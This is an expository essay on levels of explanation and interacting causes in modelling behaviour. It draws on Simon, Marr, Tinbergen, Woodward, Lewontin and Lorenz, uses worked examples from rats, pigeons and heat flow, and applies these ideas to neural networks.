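# Levels of explanation in modelling behaviour: when one level suffices and when interacting levels must be modelled together

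## Levels of explanation and what it means for one to suffice

Anyone explaining the behaviour of an animal, a person or a machine has to decide how finely to describe it and which causes to include. Some researchers start from a single factor, such as an instinct, a reflex, the physics of the body or the terrain. Others argue that inborn capacities and surroundings affect each other, so a model of either one alone will go wrong. Biologists, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have all had some version of this argument, often without separating the question of detail from the question of causes. An example from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found artificial intelligence research, shows how the two questions differ.

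In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996; first edition 1969) describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, stops to meet another ant, and leaves a path that looks irregular when drawn on paper. Simon argues that this irregularity is "really a complexity in the surface of the beach". The ant has a rough sense of where home lies and deals with obstacles as it reaches them. A robot of the same size, with similar legs and senses, might behave in much the same way if it followed a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round what it can't climb.

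Simon is making two claims here. The first is that although an ant is complicated at the level of cells and molecules, those details "may be largely irrelevant" to how it gets about. The second is that most of the path's complexity comes from outside the ant. Either could be true without the other. If the ant carried a detailed map of the beach in its head, the second claim would be false, but the first could still hold, because one could describe the map without mentioning cells. Suppose instead that one unreliable nerve cell determined whether the ant passed each pebble on the left or the right. The beach would still supply most of the twists, so the second claim would hold, but the first would fail because nobody could predict the path without looking at that cell.

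In Simon's example, the beach supplies most of the complexity of the ant's path but is not the only cause. Simon says that another *small* creature with a home in the same place might follow a similar path. A dog would step over the pebble. The ant's size, legs and goal therefore all help to determine its path.

Simon then replaces "ant" with "human being" and keeps the hypothesis, at least for thinking. His evidence includes the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which letters stand for digits. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters, and people don't try them all. Explaining why requires only rough assumptions about the person, and none about neurons. The assumptions are that each step of arithmetic takes about a second, that the steps come one at a time, and that there is little room to store new results quickly.

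But Simon adds a reservation. People store a huge amount of information in memory, and he proposes to treat it "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment". A chess master's years of study would then count as part of the environment. This is defensible, since the knowledge did come from outside, but it makes the claim about source much easier to satisfy, because everything a person has learned is attributed to the environment. *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (Simon, 1992) shows how important this reservation is. It compares predicting how someone will solve a problem, without knowing what that person has in memory, to predicting where the moon will be tomorrow without knowing where it is tonight. The prediction requires knowing the past surroundings, or the trace they left, as well as the present ones.

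A *level of explanation* is the degree of detail at which someone describes a system: its physics, its circuits, the procedure it follows or the task it solves. A *causal source* is where an influence on behaviour comes from: the inborn endowment (what the system has before experience), the past environment or the present situation. The two vary independently. For example, a beach is a single source, but one can describe it grain by grain or as slopes and pebbles.

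A description at one level can also cover several sources of behaviour. In later work on real ants, *We've Been Looking at Ant Intelligence the Wrong Way*, Wystrach reports that ants steer by the position of the sun, polarised light, the visual panorama, smells, wind, slope and a count of their own steps. One system keeps a running estimate of the straight line home, another learns the scenery along familiar routes, and a systematic search takes over when both fail. Wystrach and his colleagues also found that ants double back when they pass suddenly from familiar to unfamiliar ground, but only if they had seen the surroundings of the nest just before. This account describes a procedure without mentioning nerve cells, yet it includes systems that evolution supplied, scenery the ant has learned and what it sees now. It also includes an interaction, in the sense that the effect of one cause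 depends on the value of another, because the ant's response to the unfamiliar view depends on what it saw before. Wystrach concludes that Simon underrated the ant. That seems right about source, since the ant contributes more than a few rules about slopes and pebbles, but the findings don't affect Simon's claim about grain.

### Marr's levels and Tinbergen's questions

The best-known scheme of levels comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, and it grew out of his disappointment with explanations at a single level. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists had some striking successes recording from single nerve cells. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small, dark, moving disc, and called them "bug detectors". He later argued that an account of what individual cells signal to one another is enough to understand how the nervous system works.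 Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, admits that he shared the excitement. He changed his mind because discovering a cell that responds to hands does not explain why a visual system needs such a cell, or how to program one.

Marr illustrates what was missing with a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level concerns what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition, so a machine that multiplied the prices would be doing the wrong job. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine adds, including the notation it uses and the steps it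 follows. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry. The *implementational* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register with quite different parts, and Marr mentions a machine for playing noughts and crosses that two engineers built from a wooden construction set.

Marr calls the three levels "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware makes some procedures easier to carry out than others, but each level leaves many options open at the next. Some phenomena therefore need explaining at only one or two levels. The eye's physical machinery mostly explains the afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The flipping must involve some network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would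 accept an explanation that didn't also mention that the drawing fits two solid shapes equally well.

Marr's scheme sorts questions about one working system, from its task down to its parts. It does not sort causes by whether they lie inside or outside the system. For example, the reason the cash register adds lies with the customers, outside the machine, but still belongs to the top level. A system's environment can also be part of the bottom level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious, splits Marr's implementational level into three, one of which is the coupling between an organism and its environment.

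Explanations at different levels need not compete. Simon's example is genetics. Mendel worked out rules of inheritance with genes as abstract units. Some fifty years later biologists located the genes in chromosomes, and after another half century they explained chromosomes by the structure of DNA. Geneticists have not yet needed to go down to the level of quarks. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes a similar point about thought: a symbolic description may still be useful for stating the problem the mind solves, even if the mind uses no symbols to solve it. The *Introduction* to the collection *Levels of Explanation* describes it as near orthodoxy among philosophers that the best explanation need not be the most fundamental one; the remaining disputes are over particular cases.

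Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, proposed a different scheme in 1963. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) arranges it as a table with two rows and two columns. One row covers how a trait works and how it develops in individual animals. The other covers how the trait has affected survival and reproduction, and its evolutionary history. In each row, the first column describes the trait at one point in time and the second describes a sequence of changes.

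The question "Why does the bird sing?" can have four correct answers at once. A male may sing on a spring morning because lengthening days have raised his hormone levels and because certain brain areas drive his vocal organ. In many species he can sing his particular song because he heard adults sing it when he was young and then practised. Singing may also bring him a mate. The fourth answer is the song's evolutionary history. Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a chapter of a biology textbook, gives the example of a song that first served to claim a territory and now serves to attract mates.

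Biologists often call these four questions "levels of analysis" too, which makes them easy to confuse with Marr's levels. The questions are not grains of description, because a molecular account of how the song works and an account of it as a procedure both answer the same one of Tinbergen's questions. They also do not cleanly separate causal sources, since the question about development covers both the bird's genes and what it heard in the nest. The old debate over how much of behaviour is instinct is almost entirely about that question.

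### What it takes for a description to suffice

All four of Tinbergen's answers are true, but not every purpose needs all four. Someone who wants to predict what time the bird will sing tomorrow may need only the hormones and the time of sunrise. A description is *sufficient* when it predicts a stated behaviour over a stated range of conditions, including after interventions, and adding another level or source would gain nothing. The term has a definite meaning only when both the behaviour and the range are specified.

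Prediction is the easiest test to pass. A tracing of yesterday's ant path might predict today's quite well, as long as the ant starts from the same spot and the sand has not moved. But the tracing does not explain why the ant turned where it did. If the beach were raked flat, the tracing would no longer predict the path, while Simon's rules would correctly predict a nearly straight line.

So a description must also correctly predict what will change in the behaviour, and what will not, when somebody intervenes to change one thing. The philosopher James Woodward builds his theory of explanation on this requirement. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he argues that an explanation must rest on generalisations that remain stable under certain kinds of change, and that we can therefore use to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

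The remaining test is transfer, meaning that a description fitted to one set of conditions should hold, without refitting, in others within the stated range. Simon asks that his simple ant account for the real ant's behaviour "in the given or similar environments", so the test depends on which environments count as similar. Rules for slopes and pebbles might work on one stretch of sand but fail for an ant carried from a well-known route to strange ground. That failure would show where the rules' range ends, not that they were useless on the beach.

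The same point applies to how finely we describe a system, as the cash register shows. For an ordinary day's shopping, "it adds the prices" suffices to explain the total on the display. From that description we can predict the total, and we can predict that scanning the milk before the bread will make no difference, even for goods the shop has never stocked before. Within that range, the finer facts are irrelevant to the total once the prices are fixed. *Downward Causation and Levels* (Woodward, 2020) gives this sort of condition an exact form, which belongs with the formal arguments. If a sum has more digits than the register can hold, the total goes wrong, and we have to look at the number format to see how. We also need finer facts if we ask about a different behaviour during ordinary shopping, such as how long the machine takes or how warm it gets.

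In his article on explanation, Simon remarks that we can predict the shape of a gelatin dessert only from the mould, not from the properties of gelatin. Similarly, if people adapted perfectly to their environments, psychologists could study the environments without studying the people. Simon thinks that economists have taken this idea furthest and that their experience shows its limits. The method works only when we already know what someone wants and which options the person has. To guess what a good cook will serve tonight, we need to know what is in the refrigerator and which recipes she likes, and a book on optimal nutrition won't help much. Even for the dessert, the mould is enough to predict only the shape. To predict how soon the dessert will collapse on a warm plate, we also need to know the properties of the gelatin.

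### Neural networks and their training

Much of the recent evidence about levels and sources comes from artificial neural networks, because experimenters can inspect their insides, copy them and retrain them from scratch, which they cannot do with an ant. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the *weight* of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes on a result. The layout of units and connections is the network's *architecture*. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

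Training sets them. In the usual method the weights start out as random numbers. The program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and nudges every weight in the direction that would shrink the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its output is the input times that weight. If we want an output of 6 for an input of 2, the right weight is 3. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error, the square of the difference, is 16. With a step size of 0.1, the rule moves the weight to 2.6, then to 2.92, and each step closes four fifths of the remaining gap.

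A language model is trained by the same routine on an enormous body of text, mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Developers commonly train it further with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. The text a user types, called the *prompt*, doesn't change them, but the model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt (*in-context learning*).

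Marr's levels fit a language model less neatly than they fit a cash register. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, take the computational level to be the training task, look for the algorithm in the model's errors and associations, and put the artificial neurons and their circuits at the implementational level. One could equally call the circuits the algorithm, and the processors and memory chips the implementation. The computational level is debatable too, since a programmer who uses a model to write a website would be unlikely to describe its task as predicting tokens. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, objects on these grounds that the scheme is a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because where to draw the border between two levels is a choice that must be justified.

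Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Marr did not always draw the same lines either. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four levels, including an extra one at which a procedure is committed to particular mechanisms before hardware is considered. The scheme is still usable, but the meaning of some claims depends on where the line is drawn. "The implementation doesn't matter" is close to true if "implementation" means only the hardware, since the same weights will give nearly the same outputs on another maker's chips, apart from rounding. If it includes the weights, the claim is false for most purposes, because a different set of weights can turn the same architecture into a different model.

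Causal sources carry over from animals to networks more easily, at least at first sight.

| Causal source | In an animal | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn endowment | What it has before experience, such as its genes | Architecture, starting weights and learning rule |
| Past environment | Rearing, and everything it has learned from | Training data and rewards |
| Present situation | Terrain, weather, other animals | Prompt, tools and the task at hand |

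The correspondence is loose in several places. First, trained weights mix endowment and environment. In the example with one weight, we can still separate the two, because the value after two steps, 2.92, is the sum of 4 per cent of the starting weight, 1, and 96 per cent of the value that fits the data, 3. That simple split is no longer possible when the output is the input multiplied by two weights, because the correction to each weight depends on the current value of the other. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can identify the inborn part of the trained weights.

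It is also easy to confuse different senses of "environment". The essay *From Simon's Ant to Machine Learning* puts the computer system in the ant's place. The beach is then the data to someone studying training, but the prompt to someone typing a question, to whom the trained weights seem innate. Simon's decision about memory matters here too, because trained weights are what past experience has left inside the system. In a claim that "the environment explains the behaviour", the environment may or may not include those weights.

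A company building a language model chooses both its endowment (the architecture and learning rule) and its environment (the training text and rewards), whereas no one chooses both an ant's genes and its beach. The company often picks an architecture because earlier networks with that design learned well from similar data, so the endowment partly reflects past environments, much as genes do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, which adapts Tinbergen's questions to machines, includes human decisions in a machine's evolutionary history largely for this reason. When training uses rewards, the network's outputs also help determine which examples it learns from next.

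If a company's new model behaves differently from its old one, the architecture, the data and the rewards may all have changed, and we cannot tell from the comparison alone which change was responsible. To find out, someone has to vary one of them while holding the others fixed.

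## Formal arguments about levels and interacting causes

Changing one thing while holding another fixed can also show how much detail a description needs. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, works through an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that it pecked because the target was scarlet, or because the target was red.

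Woodward counts both statements as true. By his minimal standard, one thing causes another if at least one intervention on the first would change the second. Replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would stop the pecking, so the scarlet colour is a cause. But "scarlet" leaves out that the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon target, whereas "red" covers both shades.

Suppose we now record the exact shade of every target. Shade affects pecking, since changing it from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. But changing the shade makes no difference if the target stays red, or if it stays some other colour, as when it changes from blue to green. Woodward calls this *conditional irrelevance*. The fine variables (here the shade) are irrelevant to an effect, given the coarse ones (red or not red), if interventions on either can change the effect, but interventions on the fine variables that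 don't change the coarse ones cannot.

This condition is demanding because all shades of red must have the same effect as each other, and all the colours that aren't red must also have the same effect as each other. As with the cash register, whether the condition is met depends on which behaviour we ask about. If the pigeon pecked harder at scarlet than at maroon, the shade would be irrelevant to whether it pecked but not to how hard.

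When the condition holds, we may use the coarse description, but we don't have to. A chart of every shade, with a tick beside those that make the pigeon peck, would predict its pecking just as well. Woodward claims only that "red" does no worse than the chart, which is enough for a description to suffice. Some philosophers also want to show that the higher-level explanation would be better even for someone who could do all the physics, but Woodward doubts that anyone has trustworthy intuitions about such a case.

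Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's standards lead to explanations at the wrong level, either too low or so high that they are almost empty. The argument that they go too high uses another version of the pigeon example, in which the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum with a current. We could then say that it pecks because the target is red or someone tickles it or someone applies a current, which covers every case but explains very little.

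Woodward replies that the lumped description leaves out facts that separate variables would capture. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon whether or not the target is red, and a blindfold would stop it responding to colour but not to tickling. A model with three separate variables can represent the blindfold's effect, which a single lumped variable can't. He concedes another of Franklin-Hall's examples, a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. It tracks pecking perfectly, so it passed an earlier version of his test, but it omits every other colour. He now ranks variables by how fully they represent what the effect depends on.

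The objection that Woodward's account goes too low rests on the claim that physics will always answer more questions about how things could have gone differently. Woodward first replies that an explanation has to be one that somebody can actually produce. In the 1950s, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs electrons. A critic could respond that such human limitations are beside the point. Woodward's other reply is stronger. If the microscopic details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect, they provide no further answers about that effect, however clever the physicist.

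Woodward accepts that complete conditional irrelevance may be uncommon. The pressure of a gas, for example, depends on its temperature and volume for all but a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its molecules. He quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff on a simple computer model that reproduces realistic fluid flow while omitting most of what the fluid's particles do. They remark that if such details mattered, nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. In psychology, however, Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about nerve cells affect many phenomena even after we fix the psychological variables, and in those cases he would prefer an explanation that mixes the two levels. Researchers therefore need to find out case by case whether a coarse description suffices, as they do when they test a neural network for causal abstraction.

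### Near-decomposable systems

The pigeon's trainer arranged for shade not to matter. In nature, often no one has arranged for the details not to matter, so we need another reason to expect coarse variables to work. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, give one for systems whose parts fall into blocks, with strong connections inside each block and weak ones between blocks. They show that these *nearly decomposable* systems behave approximately like a set of independent blocks combined with a much smaller system that has one variable for each block.

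Heat in a building makes a good example. Imagine two rooms inside perfectly insulated outer walls. A thin partition divides each room into two cubicles, and a thick wall separates the rooms. Let the coupling between cubicles in the same room be 1, meaning that heat flow changes a cubicle's temperature by 1 degree per hour for each degree of difference. Let the coupling between any two cubicles in different rooms be 0.01. If T1 and T2 are the temperatures in the first room, and T3 and T4 those in the second, then

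change in T1 per hour = 1 × (T2 − T1) + 0.01 × (T3 − T1) + 0.01 × (T4 − T1)

and the other three cubicles have equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for T2 from the one for T1 gives the rate at which the gap inside the first room closes, which is 2.02 times the gap per hour. Averaging within each room and then subtracting gives the rate for the gap between the rooms, which is only 0.04 times the gap. After t hours, then,

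gap inside a room = starting gap × exp(−2.02t)

gap between room averages = starting gap × exp(−0.04t)

Suppose the first room starts with cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees and the second with cubicles at 15 and 5. After two hours, the gap between the cubicles in each room has shrunk from 10 degrees to about 0.2, while the gap between the room averages has shrunk only from 15 to 13.8. The gap between the averages takes about 100 hours to fall to 0.3 degrees.

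We can therefore model the short run and the long run separately. For the first two hours we can ignore the second room. We would then predict that the first room's average stays at 25 degrees, and the true figure is 24.4. Over the following days, one thermometer in each room is enough. Given the two averages, later averages do not depend on which cubicle was warmer, so the individual temperatures are conditionally irrelevant. This holds exactly here because every cubicle has the same coupling to the other room. If only the cubicles beside the thick wall exchanged heat with the other room, it would hold approximately, once each room had settled.

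The short-run result lets us leave out one causal source, the other room, and the long-run result lets us use a coarser grain. Neither lets us ignore the other room permanently, because weak coupling delays its influence but doesn't prevent it. After 100 hours the first room has cooled from 25 degrees to 17.6, entirely because of heat lost through the thick wall.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between blocks and to properties of the blocks, including how far each is from splitting into smaller blocks. In the building, raising the coupling between rooms from 0.01 to 0.5 would make the two rates 3 and 2. The rooms would then have no time to settle before the building did, so we would need all four thermometers throughout.

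### The exclusion argument

Woodward lets "red" and "scarlet" both be causes of the same peck. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that there is no room for both. Suppose a woman reaches for a glass of water because she is thirsty, and her thirst depends on her brain state but is not identical to it. Physical events have sufficient physical causes, so her brain state is enough to make her arm move. Her thirst could be a second sufficient cause, as when two gunmen shoot the same victim at once, but it would be odd if every action had two causes in that way. Her thirst therefore seems to have no effect. Kim's *exclusion argument* gives anyone who thinks that mental states have effects a reason to identify them with physical states, and similar reasoning seems to cast doubt on other higher-level causes too.

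One response to Kim's argument is that causes at different levels don't compete. The *Introduction* to *Levels of Explanation* illustrates this with a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of how the fire started, but the lightning strike and climate change are not, because one explains the fire at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. This doesn't quite answer Kim, though, because climate change helps cause the conditions in which lightning starts fires, whereas thirst doesn't cause the brain state it depends on.

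The interventionist reply goes further, arguing that if causes are things that make a difference, then thirst is a cause, because giving the woman a drink beforehand would have stopped her reaching. To show that thirst had no effect, someone would have to remove it while leaving her brain state unchanged, and then see her reach anyway. On Kim's own assumptions this is impossible, just as nobody can stop a target being red while keeping it scarlet. Woodward points out that we can normally set separate causes independently of each other, but not when one variable fixes another non-causally. The fact that the experiment is impossible is therefore not evidence that thirst has no effect.

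Some interventionists reverse Kim's argument. Christian List and Peter Menzies hold that when a higher-level relation would survive changes in the details beneath it, the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Woodward disagrees with both Kim and them, and thinks that both causal claims can be true and that they differ in how much detail they leave out.

The two sides disagree largely because they mean different things by a cause. Someone who means whatever physically produces the movement can accept every claim about interventions and still say that the brain state alone produced it. A modeller doesn't have to settle this disagreement. If the details of the brain are conditionally irrelevant to reaching, given thirst, a model that includes only thirst will predict when the woman reaches. If they are relevant, the model will sometimes fail, even if thirst is a real cause.

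### When the effects of two causes don't add up

Thirst and a brain state are one situation described at two levels. An animal's genes and the cage it grows up in are two separate causes, and an experimenter can change either without the other. The difficulty is to say how much each contributes. The simplest equation that allows for interaction is

y = a + bg + ce + dge

Here y is a measure of behaviour, g is the inborn endowment and e is the environment. Suppose there are two strains of animal, with g equal to 0 or 1, and two kinds of cage, with e equal to 0 or 1. Then a is the score of strain 0 in cage 0, b is the change in score if we switch only the strain, and c is the change if we switch only the cage. If we switch both, the score changes by b + c + d, so d is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. The effect of switching strains is b + de, which depends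 on the cage unless d is zero.

The best-known data of this kind come from rats. In *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, Cooper and Zubek (1958) used one strain bred to do well in mazes ("bright") and one bred to do badly ("dull"). They reared some rats of each strain in restricted cages, with only a food box and a water pan, and others in enriched cages, with ramps, slides, mirrors and balls. They then counted how often these rats, and rats from normal laboratory cages, strayed from the correct path. *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate* (Tabery, 2007) gives the average number of errors in each group.

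| Cage | Bright rats | Dull rats | Advantage of bright rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169.69 | 169.56 | −0.13 |
| Normal | 117.00 | 164.00 | 47.00 |
| Enriched | 111.25 | 119.67 | 8.42 |

For the restricted and normal cages, with dull rats in restricted cages as the baseline, a is 169.56, b is 0.13, c is −5.56 and d is −47.13. Changing the strain alone has almost no effect on errors, and changing the cage alone reduces them by fewer than six. Changing both reduces them by nearly 53, and 47 of that reduction comes from the interaction between strain and cage.

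If we instead take dull rats in normal cages as the baseline and compare normal with enriched cages, a is 164, b is −47, c is −44.33 and d is +38.58. Either change alone now reduces errors by about 45, but both together reduce them by only 53. The interaction has changed sign, and b has gone from almost nothing to −47, although the strains are the same. This is because b measures the effect of the genes only in the cage we code as 0.

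Two environments can interact in the same way. Koehl (2015), in *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity*, describes an experiment by Francis and colleagues, who transferred mouse embryos of one strain into mothers of another. Mice that were both carried and raised by mothers of the other strain behaved like that strain on most of the tests. Mice that were only carried or only raised by such mothers did not change. In terms of the equation, b and c were about zero, and d accounted for the whole effect.

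### Lewontin's argument against apportioning causes

In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it makes no sense to ask how much of a result is due to each. His article, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), compares the problem to building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But if one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would not tell us how much of the wall is due to each.

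Scientists had a standard way round this problem, the *analysis of variance*. Instead of dividing up a score, they divide up the differences between scores. For the rats, we take how far each of the six averages lies from the overall average of 141.86, square these distances and average them, which gives 680. Doing the same with the average for each strain gives 85, and with the average for each cage gives 490. The remaining 105 is the interaction:

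680 = 85 (strain) + 490 (cage) + 105 (interaction)

Lewontin objects that the figures describe one population in one set of environments and would change if either did, so they don't show that genes are responsible for an eighth of the differences in maze learning. In the rat data, the strain's share of the variation among the averages depends on which cages are included, even though the genes are the same. Leaving out the enriched cages raises the share from about 12 per cent to 28, and leaving out the restricted cages instead raises it to 43. If all the rats lived in normal cages, it would be 100 per cent, since there would be no other difference between the groups.

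He also argues against a common interpretation of the genetic part, that it is the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. In the comparison of normal and enriched cages, strain accounts for 192 out of a total of 442. But if we moved all the rats into normal cages, the variation among the averages would be 552, so removing a source of variation would increase the total. If we moved them all into enriched cages, it would be 18.

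According to Lewontin, we need to know each genotype's *norm of reaction*, the curve that shows how it develops across a range of environments. In our equation, each genotype's norm of reaction is a straight line. The lines are parallel when d is zero, and otherwise they cross somewhere. Suppose that one genotype's score is 10 + 2e and the other's is 20 + e, where e is now a temperature. The lines cross at 10 degrees. Over a range from 0 to 20 degrees, the two genotypes have the same average score. But in a population that lives between 0 and 4 degrees, the second genotype always scores higher, and an analysis of variance would assign 83 per cent of the variation to genotype and less than 2 per cent to interaction. A researcher who studied only that population would see no sign that the lines cross.

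Lewontin plots real norms of reaction, using data from Dobzhansky and Spassky on how well fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome survived at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at all three, but most did well at some temperatures and worse at others, and many of the lines cross. He concludes that the simple analysis of variance "has no use at all" for human genetics. The philosopher Northcott later argued that the method is, in general, a poor measure of how strong a cause is.

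### How much interactions matter in practice

Lewontin allows an exception when the norms of reaction are parallel, or nearly so. The difference between two genotypes is then about the same in every environment, so it does not matter which environments the population lives in. His opponents think this is usually the case. As Tabery recounts, R. A. Fisher, the statistician who devised the analysis of variance, looked for interactions in 1923. He and a colleague grew several varieties of potato with different fertilisers and found departures from simple addition no larger than chance would produce. Later defenders of the method, including the psychologist Arthur Jensen and the philosopher Neven Sesardic, have also held that interactions are rare.

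Even when two causes interact, their *main effects*, meaning the average effect of each cause across the values of the other, may be large enough to be useful. In the rat data, a model that simply adds the effects of strain and cage accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation among the six averages. It gives the right answer for both strains about whether richer cages reduce errors. It is less useful for choosing a strain, because it gives the bright rats an advantage of 18 errors in every cage, when the real advantage is 47 in normal cages and zero in restricted ones.

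Mice show a similar mixture in a study Koehl describes, in which Crabbe and colleagues tested the same strains in several laboratories with the same equipment and procedures. Strain accounted for 30 to 80 per cent of the variability, depending on the behaviour, and several known differences between strains appeared again. Yet on some tests the size of those differences depended on the laboratory. A researcher could reasonably use the main effects to guess which strain would score higher, while distrusting a small difference found in only one laboratory.

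Other interactions depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a field yields 10 tonnes, fertiliser would double the yield, and a better variety would triple it. With both, the field yields 60 tonnes. The interaction is large when yield is measured in tonnes, because fertiliser adds 10 tonnes to the old variety and 30 to the new one. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so on a logarithmic scale fertiliser adds the same amount to both varieties, and the interaction disappears. If a neural network's output is its input multiplied by two weights, and all the numbers are positive, the interaction between the weights also disappears on a logarithmic scale. Fisher recommended a change of scale for such cases.

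A change of scale can remove only some interactions. In restricted cages the two strains of rat make practically the same number of errors, and in normal cages they make very different numbers. Any new scale that keeps the scores in order will keep equal scores equal and unequal scores unequal, so strain will still matter in one cage and not in the other. Norms of reaction that cross will also cross on every such scale. Even when a change of scale does remove an interaction, it may not help with a decision. If fertiliser raises the yields of two varieties by the same proportion, the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, but a farmer with one bag should still put it on the higher-yielding variety, where it will add more tonnes to sell.

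In 1990 the psychologist Douglas Wahlsten raised a different doubt about the claim that interactions are rare, arguing that experiments are often too small to detect them. With two strains and two cages, we estimate a main effect by averaging two differences, which cancels some of the noise, but we estimate the interaction by subtracting one difference from the other, which adds their noise together. The interaction estimate is twice as uncertain, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many animals, and detecting one half that size takes sixteen times as many. An experiment can therefore find clear main effects and no significant interaction even though an important one exists. Fisher's potato experiment, and others that failed to find an interaction, are weak evidence that there was none unless they were large enough to have detected it.

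### Statistical and developmental interaction

The two sides have often meant different things by "interaction". Tabery traces one meaning to Fisher and the other to the biologist Lancelot Hogben, who corresponded with Fisher about it in 1933. For Fisher, an interaction was a statistical fact about a population, that separate effects did not add up. Hogben was interested in development, the process by which genes and surroundings together produce an individual. One of his examples was a strain of fruit fly that grows a deformed abdomen in humid conditions but looks normal in dry ones.

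Causes can interact in development without any statistical interaction. Children with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can't properly break down a substance found in ordinary food, and its build-up damages their brains. A special diet prevents most of the damage. The disorder therefore depends on both genes and diet, but in a population where everyone eats ordinary food, all the differences it causes would count as genetic. More generally, Lewontin points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in this sense and still change completely when the environment does. A small interaction term in an analysis of variance therefore doesn't rebut claims about development, such as those in Daniel Lehrman's criticism of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinct.

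A test can also produce an interaction that doesn't come from the rats. If a maze is so easy that good learners make hardly any errors, a better cage can't improve their scores much, but it can still improve the scores of poor learners. This might partly explain why the gap between the two strains narrowed in enriched cages. An easy maze can't explain why the strains also scored similarly in restricted cages, where both made about 170 errors, though an upper limit on error scores might.

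Tabery argues that the two meanings belong together, because a statistical interaction that isn't produced by the test measures the result of causes that depend on each other during development. Cooper and Zubek looked for a mechanism in the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that varied stimulation, especially early in life, builds up connected groups of nerve cells. They suggested that dull rats need more stimulation than bright ones to build these groups. A normal cage would then provide enough for bright rats but not for dull ones, a restricted cage too little for either, and an enriched cage enough for both. If they were right, a cage somewhere between restricted and normal should help bright rats before it helps dull ones, a prediction nobody could have derived from the figures 85, 490 and 105.

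## Rearing experiments with animals and neural networks

Cooper and Zubek deprived the rats in their restricted cages of many kinds of experience at once, so they could not tell from the maze scores which kinds a rat had needed. Other researchers have withheld one kind of experience at a time, usually to find out whether animals learn a behaviour or have it by instinct. More recently, some have trained neural networks on simulated views of the chambers in which they reared chicks, to test whether the chicks could have learned what they seemed to know already.

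### Lorenz's theory of instinct

For many animal psychologists of the 1930s, an instinct was a drive towards a goal, such as having a nest. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz used the word more narrowly, for a movement that one could film, such as the movement of neck and beak with which a bird catches an insect (Brigandt, 2004, *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*). On this view, a bird can build a nest without any idea of a nest. The sight of building material sets off grasping, grasping sets off the movement that works the material into the nest, and the bird is then ready to respond to the next piece.

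By 1950 Lorenz had a full account of how such a movement comes about. Energy for the movement builds up in a nervous centre while the animal isn't performing it, and a releasing mechanism holds the energy back. When the right stimulus appears, such as a small insect flying past, the mechanism releases the energy and the animal makes the movement in its fixed form. This uses up the energy, so for a while the movement is harder to trigger again. Lorenz compared this to a tank that fills from a tap and empties through a valve held shut by a spring. The stimulus is a weight pulling on the valve. The fuller the tank, the less weight it takes to open the valve, and eventually the water forces it open without any weight.

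The last case corresponds to what Lorenz called a *vacuum activity*, in which a bird goes through the whole insect-catching movement with no insect there. He thought this ruled out explaining the movement by its goal, since the bird achieves nothing by it. Lorenz and Tinbergen found evidence for the fixed form in greylag geese, which roll a stray egg back to the nest with the underside of the bill. When they took the egg away halfway, the goose kept drawing its bill towards its chest and stopped only the small sideways movements that had kept the egg on course.

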